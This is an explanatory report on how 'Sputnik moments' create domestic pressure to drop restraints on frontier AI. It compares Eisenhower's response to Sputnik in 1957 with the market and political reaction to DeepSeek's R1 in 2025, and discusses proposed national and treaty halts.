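# Sputnik moments and domestic pressure to abandon AI restraint

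## What is a Sputnik moment, and which AI restraints could one undo?

A Sputnik moment is an event that suddenly convinces a country that a rival has matched or passed it in an important technology. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, whose launch by the Soviet Union on 4 October 1957 caused great alarm in the United States. American politicians and commentators have since applied the phrase to competition with China, lately most often in artificial intelligence (AI). Many used it in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones.

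A growing number of researchers, legislators and company heads have asked governments to slow or stop work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many of them fear that developers will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. The usual reply, known as the race argument, is that limits at home will give a lead to a rival that does not accept them. This argument should be most persuasive just after the rival has done something impressive, so anyone who wants a government to restrain AI has to consider whether the restraint would last after such an event.

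### Event, audience and rival

An event counts as a Sputnik moment only if people can see it, it surprises them, and it comes from a country whose strength they fear.

In 1957 Americans could go outside and watch evidence of the Soviet launch cross the night sky, as an opinion piece in The Hill recalled in late 2024. AI advances arrive as test scores, prices and demonstrations, which most people need someone else to interpret. AI companies also overtake one another by small steps, sometimes within weeks, whereas a satellite either reaches orbit or does not. That is one reason *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that R1 was not a Sputnik moment. It describes the AI race as continuous and iterative, with no single demonstration that settles who leads.

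Surprise depends on what the audience expected, which may be very different from what specialists knew. Even a steep decline is not a Sputnik moment if people already expected it. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, described a growing consensus in the capital that the United States had fallen behind China or might soon do so, but held that no single, transformative Sputnik moment had occurred. It also matters that the surprise comes from a rival. A model like R1 from a Japanese or British company would probably have unsettled investors too, but it is hard to imagine it setting off a debate about national security.

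People use the phrase much more loosely than this. The piece in The Hill had already declared "AI's Sputnik moment" over an earlier DeepSeek model that few Americans noticed. *China's AI Surge* (Manning, 2025), an American Security Project report, has "The New Sputnik Moment" in its subtitle, though it was published on 14 January 2025, six days before R1 came out, and the phrase did not refer to a particular event. CNAS noted that officials and lawmakers had been calling for a new Sputnik moment because the old one had brought new institutions and a great deal of research money. Someone who announces a Sputnik moment may therefore be reporting public shock or trying to create it.

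### What the rival can do and what people believe

From here on, "shock" means sudden public evidence of a rival's progress, whether or not the rival's real position has changed. A rival may pull ahead without causing a shock if it does so in secret or too gradually to startle anyone. A product may also alarm the public while leaving the real balance about where it was.

In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a January 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts sets a strict test for a Sputnik moment in AI: China must actually surpass American capabilities. R1 failed this test on several counts. DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips bought before export controls (government limits on sales abroad) covered them in October 2023, and its founder named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Western companies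 already knew many of the techniques. And because DeepSeek had published its models, those companies could copy the improvements and run them on more computing power.

Roberts sees two ways China could pass the test. Chinese companies might use cheap, good-enough models in factories, cities and business processes across the economy until the productivity gains added up to a real lead. Americans would then slowly realise that they had backed the wrong strategy. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach to advanced AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies spent nearly everything on making existing kinds of model bigger. Roberts calls this the more traditional sort of Sputnik moment because it would come as a sudden discovery.

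The strict test is useful for judging who is ahead but less useful for predicting politics, because legislators and voters act on what they believe at the time. In Roberts's own account of 1957, panic followed from a *perceived* gap. If a correction arrives six months later, the law may already have changed. A lead that China gained slowly through practical use would meet Roberts's test but might never produce the week of headlines in which governments drop their commitments. Whether a restraint survives therefore depends first on what people believe about the gap, though the real gap matters for judging whether dropping the restraint would be wise.

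### One side stops and the other goes on

Suppose one or more states halt frontier AI, meaning they commit to stop developing AI above a stated level of capability or computing power. A rival never joined the halt, or joined and is cheating. Later, people in the halting states learn that the rival has a system better than anything they have.

If the leading side stops and the other continues, the other will predictably catch up, though the timing is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might draw level in around six months. On that estimate, a halt by the United States alone would create the conditions for a Sputnik moment within its first year. The gap would close steadily, but public awareness of it would probably jump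 on the day of a release or leak.

Neither 1957 nor January 2025 quite matches this, because the United States had no halt on satellites to abandon when Sputnik went up, and none on AI when R1 appeared. Both times, it could respond by doing more of what it was already doing. A government with a halt in place would first have to undo a commitment, and how hard that is depends on the kind of commitment and who has the power to end it.

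### Restraints from the weakest to the strongest

Restraint here means any deliberate limit on developing or releasing AI. In the mildest kind, developers test a model for dangers before release and share the results with a government. President Joe Biden introduced such a duty by executive order in 2023, for systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The duty to submit test results ended that day. A software-industry representative told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that some other parts of the programme would probably stay until federal agencies replaced them (*Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). DeepSeek released R1 on the same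 day, but Trump was keeping a campaign promise, as Frazier (2025) pointed out in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*. The episode shows how quickly a new president can end a restraint that rests only on an executive order.

Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 is weaker. It asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly creates no compulsory licence. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the concern was that the earlier text could hinder American competitiveness.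 The race argument helped weaken the restraint before Trump signed it.

A limit on release goes further by keeping a finished model from the public or from all but selected users. Companies have mostly imposed such limits on themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades, and it held the model back (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A company can lift its own limit at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to hold this power instead, with compulsory tests and the authority to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Officials could still lift a block case by case, without a vote. Because the model already exists, lifting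 the limit takes effect at once, so a country that had only delayed its releases could answer a rival's announcement within days.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, usually in coordination with others. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for this. The signatories wrote that the world does not yet have those tools, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The four largest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But judging by Mowshowitz's (2026) survey in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pacing still consisted of proposals for legislation and voluntary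 steps by companies in early December. Any participant can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time, and the others then have little reason to stay. A binding contract between the companies would be more durable, but American antitrust law might forbid it, as Felstead (2026) pointed out in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

A national halt would stop development within one country by law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a US bill to impose one. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models.

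The ban would be harder to remove than the pause. Repealing the ban would require both houses of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. That can take weeks when party leaders agree and years when they do not, and a determined minority in the Senate can usually hold up a bill. The pause ends once the agency finishes its rules, so a president who wanted development to resume could press the agency to finish early, without a vote in Congress. A president could also enforce either provision loosely. In Britain, repeal could be quicker because a government with a solid majority can generally pass what it wants.

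Restarting AI development after a halt would take longer than repealing the halt. After a real halt, the country would have no newer models waiting for release. Developers would have to reassemble teams and computing power and then spend months on training, so a repeal passed in the week of a shock would not immediately close the gap that caused the alarm.

### A treaty halt: the MIRI draft

The strongest restraint is a halt that several states agree to by treaty. The fullest current proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) briefly describes its fifteen articles.

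The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join them. The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The states would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. This ceiling is low. R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the maximum, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips (Nvidia's H100s, as of 2025), or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The states would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise let developers reach dangerous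 capabilities beneath the ceiling. People could keep using existing models.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so neither could amend the treaty without the other. A technical body could adjust the training limits more easily, but either country could veto the change. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to loosen it. That seems right for pressure inside one of the two countries, but these rules would not help if both governments wanted looser limits at the same time, for instance because a third country had surprised them.

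A state could also leave the treaty. The draft allows withdrawal when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a country's supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from earlier arms-control treaties. A government could well cite a rival's sudden breakthrough as such an event. It would have to give 12 months' notice, as under the Outer Space Treaty, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. American presidents have given notice of withdrawal from treaties without a vote in Congress, so the decision itself could be as quick as revoking an executive order.

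Unusually, the draft treaty would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, during the 12-month notice period. If the state tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A government that left lawfully to catch up with a rival would therefore lose the means to do so. Its realistic alternative would be to break the treaty openly and keep the chips, which the notice period would not delay.

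### No halt to observe

No government has an AI halt in force as of December 2026. The Sanders bill is still a proposal. More than 70 British legislators asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the United Nations in September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, Aguirre was still calling on governments that same week to halt the most dangerous lines of development (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

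Evidence about how an AI halt would fare has to come from weaker AI restraints and from other technologies, and neither is a close match. Biden's testing rule was revoked in a day, but he had created it with one signature, and hardly anyone outside the industry would have noticed its absence. A treaty that had already cost companies large sums, and that inspectors were enforcing on both sides, would have more supporters and more opponents. Nuclear agreements are much closer to the MIRI draft in legal form, but they limited weapons that the public already feared. An AI halt would withhold a technology that more than a billion people use and that many of them like.

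## What did Sputnik change in American policy, and who demanded the change?

When Sputnik 1 went up, President Dwight D. Eisenhower was trying to keep the defence budget near $38 billion a year and to prevent the country's satellite project from becoming a race with the Soviet Union. Over the following year he made some concessions on both. The formerly secret notes of his meetings, now public, show how much he conceded, to whom, and what he expected in return.

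### From Sputnik 1 to NASA

The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. Eisenhower's officials had given the American project, Vanguard, to a Navy laboratory that did no work on ballistic missiles. This would let scientists everywhere share its data and keep the project from interfering with the Army's and Air Force's missiles. But Vanguard needed an entirely new rocket, which would not be ready before 1958, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 history from Cornell University Press.

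The Soviet Union used a military missile instead, and on 4 October 1957 it put a 184-pound metal sphere into orbit. The rocket worried people most, because one that could lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November, carrying a dog and weighing about 1,120 pounds. Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* contrasts these weights with the 3.5 pounds planned for the first Vanguard satellite.

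American alarm may have helped bring about the second Sputnik launch. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007), the first launch had not impressed Soviet leaders much, but the outcry in the American press convinced them to go ahead with another.

On 7 November the National Security Council, where the president discussed defence and foreign policy with senior officials, heard the Gaither Report. The panel that wrote it had begun work in the spring, before Sputnik, on a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters, but ended up reviewing all of American nuclear defence. The panel warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might find the American bomber force almost completely vulnerable. It wanted 600 of the first intercontinental missiles instead of the planned 80, and 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60. These and its other urgent proposals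 would cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. The report was secret but leaked within a month, and the Washington Post published a summary in December.

Eisenhower announced on television the same evening that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser, and that one official would direct all missile development. On 6 December, in front of invited press, the first Vanguard rocket rose about three feet and exploded. Newspapers called it "Flopnik". An Army team under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958.

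By February 1958 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new office in the Defense Department, was in charge of all military space projects. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July, and it opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik 1's launch. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching and for student loans.

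### How much the budget rose

The Defense Department first responded to the shock with a list of spending additions worth $2.14 billion, which officials presented on 22 November. According to the National Security Council (1957) minutes for that day, the largest item was $700 million for military and civilian pay. Another $570 million was for faster missile development and production, and $180 million was for keeping more bombers on alert and spreading them over more bases. Satellites and outer space, the field in which the Soviet Union had just taken the lead, accounted for $100 million, only about a twentieth of the total.

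On 5 December, Neil McElroy, the new defence secretary, brought Eisenhower revised figures, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). He wanted another $1.26 billion for fiscal year 1958, which would end the following June. The department could then commit $36.6 billion in new money for that year and $38.8 billion for the next, an increase of about $2 billion. Actual spending would rise more slowly, from $38.6 billion to $39.4 billion, or about 2 per cent. McElroy remarked that there was "no panic in that kind of a program".

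Much of the post-Sputnik increase brought the budget back to the level Eisenhower had wanted before Sputnik. He told the Gaither panel on 4 November that he had asked Congress for $38 billion and received less than $36 billion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). Time's *The Race to Come* noted that some of the loudest critics of low defence spending sat in the Congress that had cut the budget by about $2 billion.

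On 5 December Eisenhower said that about two-thirds of the supplementary funds were more to stabilise public opinion than to meet a real need to go faster, and McElroy agreed. Eisenhower was giving a lot of thought to "what is the figure that will create confidence", and he hoped that confidence about security would spread to the struggling economy. If he meant two-thirds of the $1.26 billion, that comes to roughly $840 million. He made the remark in conversation and the notes contain no calculation behind it, so the exact fraction doesn't mean much. But he approved the supplement even though he plainly thought most of it answered a political need.

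### Why Eisenhower did not want a race

Eisenhower expected the contest with the Soviet Union to last for decades. Someone had advised him to call for a short burst of effort and avoid mentioning forty years. He told the Gaither panel that this would be inaccurate, and that Americans would have to carry the load until the Soviet system changed from within. Democracies could apparently make such efforts only in a crisis, he said, but "we do not think government by crisis is the right process". He had to keep up support for a long programme without hysteria.

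Eisenhower also feared that very high spending would damage the economy and, through it, American freedom. He asked whether the Gaither panel wanted to bring back the economic controls he had abolished on taking office. On 7 November, he told the National Security Council that if they were sitting in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the panel's whole programme regardless of its effect on the people. The remark is in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

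A more practical objection to buying missiles in a hurry was that the first models would soon be obsolete. They ran on liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch, and solid-fuel missiles were already in development. If the country bought hundreds of the early type, it would want to replace them within a few years.

Eisenhower at first tried to keep American satellite policy unchanged. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that the whole scientific community would get into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told everyone present to answer questions from Congress and the press by saying that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, another official, wondered whether the plan was good enough and whether the United States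 should try to achieve the next breakthrough first, such as putting a person in orbit or reaching the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not set up a vast programme of research in unknown areas and try to outdo the Russians in each.

Two days before that meeting, however, Eisenhower had asked for an Army rocket to be made ready to launch a satellite, according to NASA's history of the period. The order took a month to reach von Braun's base in Alabama, and the public heard of it only then. In the meantime, Eisenhower defended the existing plan in public while preparing an alternative.

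### What he knew and could not reveal

Eisenhower was calm partly because he had secret photographs. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, and their pictures showed that the Soviets were still in the early stages of testing intercontinental missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts the Soviet lead at no more than a few months. The much larger "missile gap" that critics warned of turned out not to exist.

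Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, advised Eisenhower to tell Americans that the country could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude. This would have answered many of the critics, but Eisenhower refused because it would have put the flights at risk. The flights were also a serious provocation, and he admitted that he would have treated Soviet flights over the United States as an act of war.

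Eisenhower had reason to partly welcome Sputnik because of a second secret. The Air Force was working on satellites that could replace the U-2, and American officials wanted other countries to accept that a satellite may pass over any territory. Sputnik 1 crossed nearly every country on earth, and nobody protested. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

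Quarles did admit to the National Security Council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than Americans had believed. Robert Sprague had taken over the Gaither panel when its chairman fell ill, and after the meeting on 7 November he told a smaller group how few American bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day. He said the Air Force had since improved this but the weakness still needed urgent correction. Eisenhower had already agreed that the bombers should be spread over more bases. The shock of Sputnik therefore drew money to a real weakness, though it had little to do with satellites.

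It is unclear whether the public would have been calmer if Eisenhower had revealed more. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant defence secretary, told a House subcommittee that Americans would have had more confidence in their missiles if they had known more about them. But there is evidence that disclosure could also cause anger. On 21 October the trade magazine Aviation Week disclosed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* describes how the magazine's editor, Robert Hotz, was furious that officials had known about Soviet progress and kept it from the public, and how other newspapers took up the charge. The U-2 photographs might have both reassured and angered people, because they would have shown that no Soviet missile force was in place, but also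 that Eisenhower had been watching for more than a year without telling the public.

### Who asked for more

Demands for change began in Congress within days of the launch. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, called the satellite further proof of growing communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's spending cuts. Styles Bridges, a Republican senator, said that Americans should care less about the tailfins on their cars and prepare for "blood, sweat and tears". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, played the largest part. According to one of his aides, he began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. He opened the hearings on 25 November, and in January he told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth".

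Johnson seems to have been sincerely shaken by Sputnik, but he also expected to compete with Symington for the 1960 presidential nomination. He arranged for his own subcommittee to hold the hearings, and gave them a bipartisan tone that would make Symington look partisan. In the previous decade Republicans had gained politically by accusing Democrats of weakness towards communism, and Democrats could now accuse Republicans of the same.

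Sputnik gave people who had already wanted more money a much better argument. Von Braun was showing McElroy around the Army's rocket base when the news came, and begged him to let the team launch a satellite, promising to do it in sixty days. The Air Force set up a "Directorate of Astronautics" to establish its claim to space, but the Defense Department made it withdraw the plan within a week. Army officers answered the Air Force's claim by arguing that whoever controls the land will control the space above it.

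The armed services kept asking for more money after Explorer reached orbit, and by March 1958 they had requested another $10 billion. The Defense Department cut this to about $1.65 billion after long discussion. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower told Killian the requests showed a lack of responsibility and made it hard to keep confidence in the heads of the services. He then reviewed the reduced list and accepted several items, including $456 million for more bombers and the tanker aircraft to refuel them.

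### Did the public panic?

The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic over Sputnik and that the sense of crisis came from politicians and journalists. Polls from the time mostly support this view. Launius, by contrast, writes that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the American mood on 5 October 1957.

Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had advised the military and the National Science Foundation, reviewed the polls at a seminar in October 1958. The seminar record, *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), is available online from NASA.

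| Pollster | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Survey Research Center | The American public, six months before the launch | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | People in Baltimore | 60% had heard of satellites but only about 17% had a realistic idea of them, with little change after the launch; 54% had no idea how the Russians had done it |
| Gallup | People in Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
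| Minneapolis Star and Tribune | People in Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success |
| Opinion Research Corporation | Area not stated | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |

Two months after the first launch, only an estimated 4 per cent of Americans had seen either satellite. Michael concluded that any trauma had been in Washington, not among the general public. Officials had judged the public mood from the newspapers and assumed that people were far more worried than they were.

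*Eisenhower for Our Time* describes a survey by Claude Robinson that had similar results. His interviewers spoke to people in the days after Sputnik and again after Explorer. They found that 95 per cent knew about Sputnik, but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. Eighty per cent believed the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Robinson headed the Opinion Research Corporation, so the last row above may include some of the same interviews.

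The seminar record gives no sample sizes, and several of the polls covered only one state or one or two cities. The answers were also less complacent than Michael suggested. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 49 per cent of people thought the United States was behind, and someone who expects the country to catch up may still want the government to hurry. The reporter and pollster Samuel Lubell found that people in New Jersey seemed unconcerned but had misgivings and wanted something done.

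Other evidence suggests real fear. According to NASA's summary of a report dated 17 October 1957, the United States Information Agency, which followed opinion abroad, concluded that "near-hysteria" in the United States was alarming friendly countries. Wilkinson quotes readers' letters from that autumn. One Los Angeles Times reader feared a Soviet missile attack like Pearl Harbor, "only a million times worse". A man wrote to Aviation Week that Soviet satellites might send down beams to make American nuclear weapons decay, though later letters corrected his physics.

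These letters show that some people were badly frightened, but not how many. People who write to newspapers are not a cross-section of the country, and Wilkinson deliberately concentrated on sources that fed the idea of a crisis. Raymond Bauer, the other speaker at the 1958 seminar, gave a warning from an earlier tariff dispute, in which 90 per cent of the letters to Congress favoured protection while polls showed a majority for the trade act that protectionists opposed.

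Frightened people did not all want the same thing. One New York Times reader wanted the country to throw off its lethargy and urgently build missiles and satellites. Another asked for strict international control of space, and a Washington Post reader wanted greater efforts at disarmament. The government was then proposing at the United Nations that missiles in outer space be put under international control.

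The fall in Eisenhower's popularity is weak evidence that Sputnik caused a panic. Gallup had it at 79 per cent in January 1957 and 57 per cent in November, but the economy was struggling, and in September he had sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school integration. Robinson found that the decline came in the summer and that Sputnik did not add to it.

A minority of Americans were probably frightened, a larger group was uneasy but confident, and many hardly thought about Sputnik. But Eisenhower told the National Security Council on 7 November that he had been told that day that fear had pervaded the population. If the polls are right, he spent most of a defence supplement on reassuring a public that was already fairly calm. The money may have done more to reassure members of Congress, business leaders and allied governments, some of whom were alarmed.

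### What Sputnik caused and what it only hastened

NASA is the clearest example of a change that probably would not have happened without Sputnik, at least not so soon. As late as 4 February 1958, Eisenhower wanted to keep all space work in the Defense Department. When a Republican senator argued for a probe to the moon, he replied that he did not think the country had an enemy there. But senators were introducing bills to organise space policy, and he asked his science advisers for a recommendation. They recommended a civilian agency, and by March he had agreed. The new agency was built from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an aviation research body founded in 1915 that had already begun to work on spaceflight.

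ARPA also grew out of the crisis, although the problem it addressed was older. The Army, Navy and Air Force had competed for years to develop similar missiles, and McElroy now had the political backing to take new projects away from them.

Work on the education act was under way before the launch. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that the conflict over desegregation had led the administration to give up hope of passing a bill to build classrooms and to turn to science and mathematics teaching instead. Sputnik made the act much easier to pass. Eisenhower proposed a four-year programme costing $1.6 billion, with 10,000 scholarships a year. The Senate voted for 23,000. The House replaced the scholarships with loans and its version prevailed, which suited Eisenhower. Folsom's account may make the plan sound more settled than it was, but it suggests that Sputnik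 sped up an existing idea and increased support for it.

Missile programmes were even further along. The country spent $3 million on missiles in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957, and four large missiles were well advanced when Sputnik flew. In late December Killian called American progress impressive and said the country was probably behind because it had started later. Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, similarly argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik. This is persuasive for reconnaissance satellites, which the Air Force was already developing, but harder to reconcile with Eisenhower's change of mind about NASA.

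Explorer 1, by contrast, is the closest case in this episode to a restraint that a shock undid. In September 1956 one of von Braun's rockets climbed 682 miles, high enough to launch a satellite, but his superiors had warned the team beforehand not to put one in the nose cone. The Army had the technology, and the government was holding it back. Once the order arrived on 8 November 1957, the team reached orbit in twelve weeks. A government holding back a finished AI model would be in a similar position.

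### What Eisenhower refused

| Demand | Who made it | Eisenhower's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3–5 billion a year more for defence | Gaither panel | An increase of about $2 billion | *Eisenhower for Our Time* |
| A further $10 billion for the services | Army, Navy and Air Force | Considered a list of about $1.65 billion | State Department |
| A crash project for missiles, like the one that built the atomic bomb | Various advocates | Refused as disruptive; put one official in charge of missiles | State Department |
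| A national shelter programme | Civil defence officials, and the Gaither panel with less urgency | Ranked it low among priorities | State Department |
| A Department of Science and Technology | Senator Hubert Humphrey and others | Opposed it; proposed NASA | Launius |

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, supported him on shelters, arguing that if the United States protected its own people and left the British and French exposed, it would lose its European allies. In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for more reports on shelters, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

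Eisenhower responded to most of these demands by agreeing to something smaller, which let members of Congress say they had won action while he kept spending close to the level he wanted. He gave way outright once, when Johnson insisted on a Space Council to advise the president. Eisenhower did not want one, but he accepted it in July 1958 to get the NASA bill through quickly.

A budget limit suits this kind of bargaining, because a president can raise it by 2 per cent and still have a limit. Someone defending an AI halt would have fewer small concessions to offer. The government could pay for more safety research or better intelligence about the rival, but if it allowed even one training run above the ceiling, most people at home and abroad would consider the halt over.

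Eisenhower was also unusually well placed to say no. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, so it was hard to call him naive about defence, and the Constitution barred him from running again. He had photographs showing that the danger was smaller than it looked. In the autumn of 1958 he was even able to suspend American nuclear tests. Yet he approved hundreds of millions of dollars in spending that he himself estimated the country's defence did not really need.

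## What changed in US markets and politics after DeepSeek released R1?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply the following Monday, 27 January. In the week between, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and signed a replacement, so neither decision was a response to the market fall. Politicians later cited R1 in support of these and many other decisions.

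### From the release to the market fall

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of a quantitative trading business. R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, much like OpenAI's earlier o1. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. On the day DeepSeek released R1, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang. But R1 took nearly a week to become big news in the West, according to *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025).

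Trump took office on 20 January, revoked Biden's AI order the same day and signed its replacement on the 23rd. That week he also announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres. By Friday the 24th, people in the tech industry were arguing about R1. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla wrote on X that DeepSeek was faking its low costs to damage American companies. DeepSeek's app then went to the top of Apple's App Store. On Sunday the 26th, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, wrote just before trading began on Monday that shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would probably open more than 10 per cent down.

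Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 per cent in a day, and its market value dropped by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had ever had, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres with Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7 per cent, according to NBC DFW. American shares as a whole lost over $1 trillion, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025).

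Investors were reacting mainly to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained a model for about $5.6 million. If a nearly first-rate model cost so little, AI companies might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. But the figure was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and DeepSeek had already published that number in December, as Quartz pointed out. It also covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments.

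In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to put V3's training cost in context. He cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which would have cost around $1 billion. He also guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was already falling about fourfold a year, which would make V3 roughly as cheap as expected. Amodei runs a competitor and had an interest in playing DeepSeek down, but he was right that one training run is only a small part of what a company spends. DeepSeek's own paper on V3 made the same distinction.

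The most alarming number had therefore been public for a month. Amodei thought V3 was a more impressive piece of engineering than R1 and should have drawn attention when it came out. Most people noticed only after the app became popular and a famous investor posted about it.

Nvidia's shares recovered quickly at first. On 18 February, 22 days after the fall, they traded above $143, higher than just before it, The Japan Times (2025) reported. *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive said the same week that investors had misread R1. The price then dropped to about $94 in April and did not set another record close until late June, at $154.31, according to Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record*. R1 alone does not explain the April low, because new trade restrictions and a wider fall in technology shares hurt the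 price that month.

The companies that buy the most chips barely reacted. Goodrich noted in February that Microsoft and Meta were keeping their spending plans. A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* called the episode "more of a hiccup". The share price is a poor measure of national alarm, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, while politicians were worried about China winning.

### What people asked for

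Trump first responded on the evening of 27 January, speaking to House Republicans in Florida. In the official transcript, Trump (2025), *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, his tone is less alarmed than that of the headlines. He called the release of DeepSeek's AI a "wake-up call", but he also said several times that it was a positive development, because American companies could now get the same result for less money. He doubted whether anyone knew if the cost claim was true. He promised to "unleash our tech companies" but announced no new AI measures. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no, in an exchange published by the Internet Governance Project (2025).

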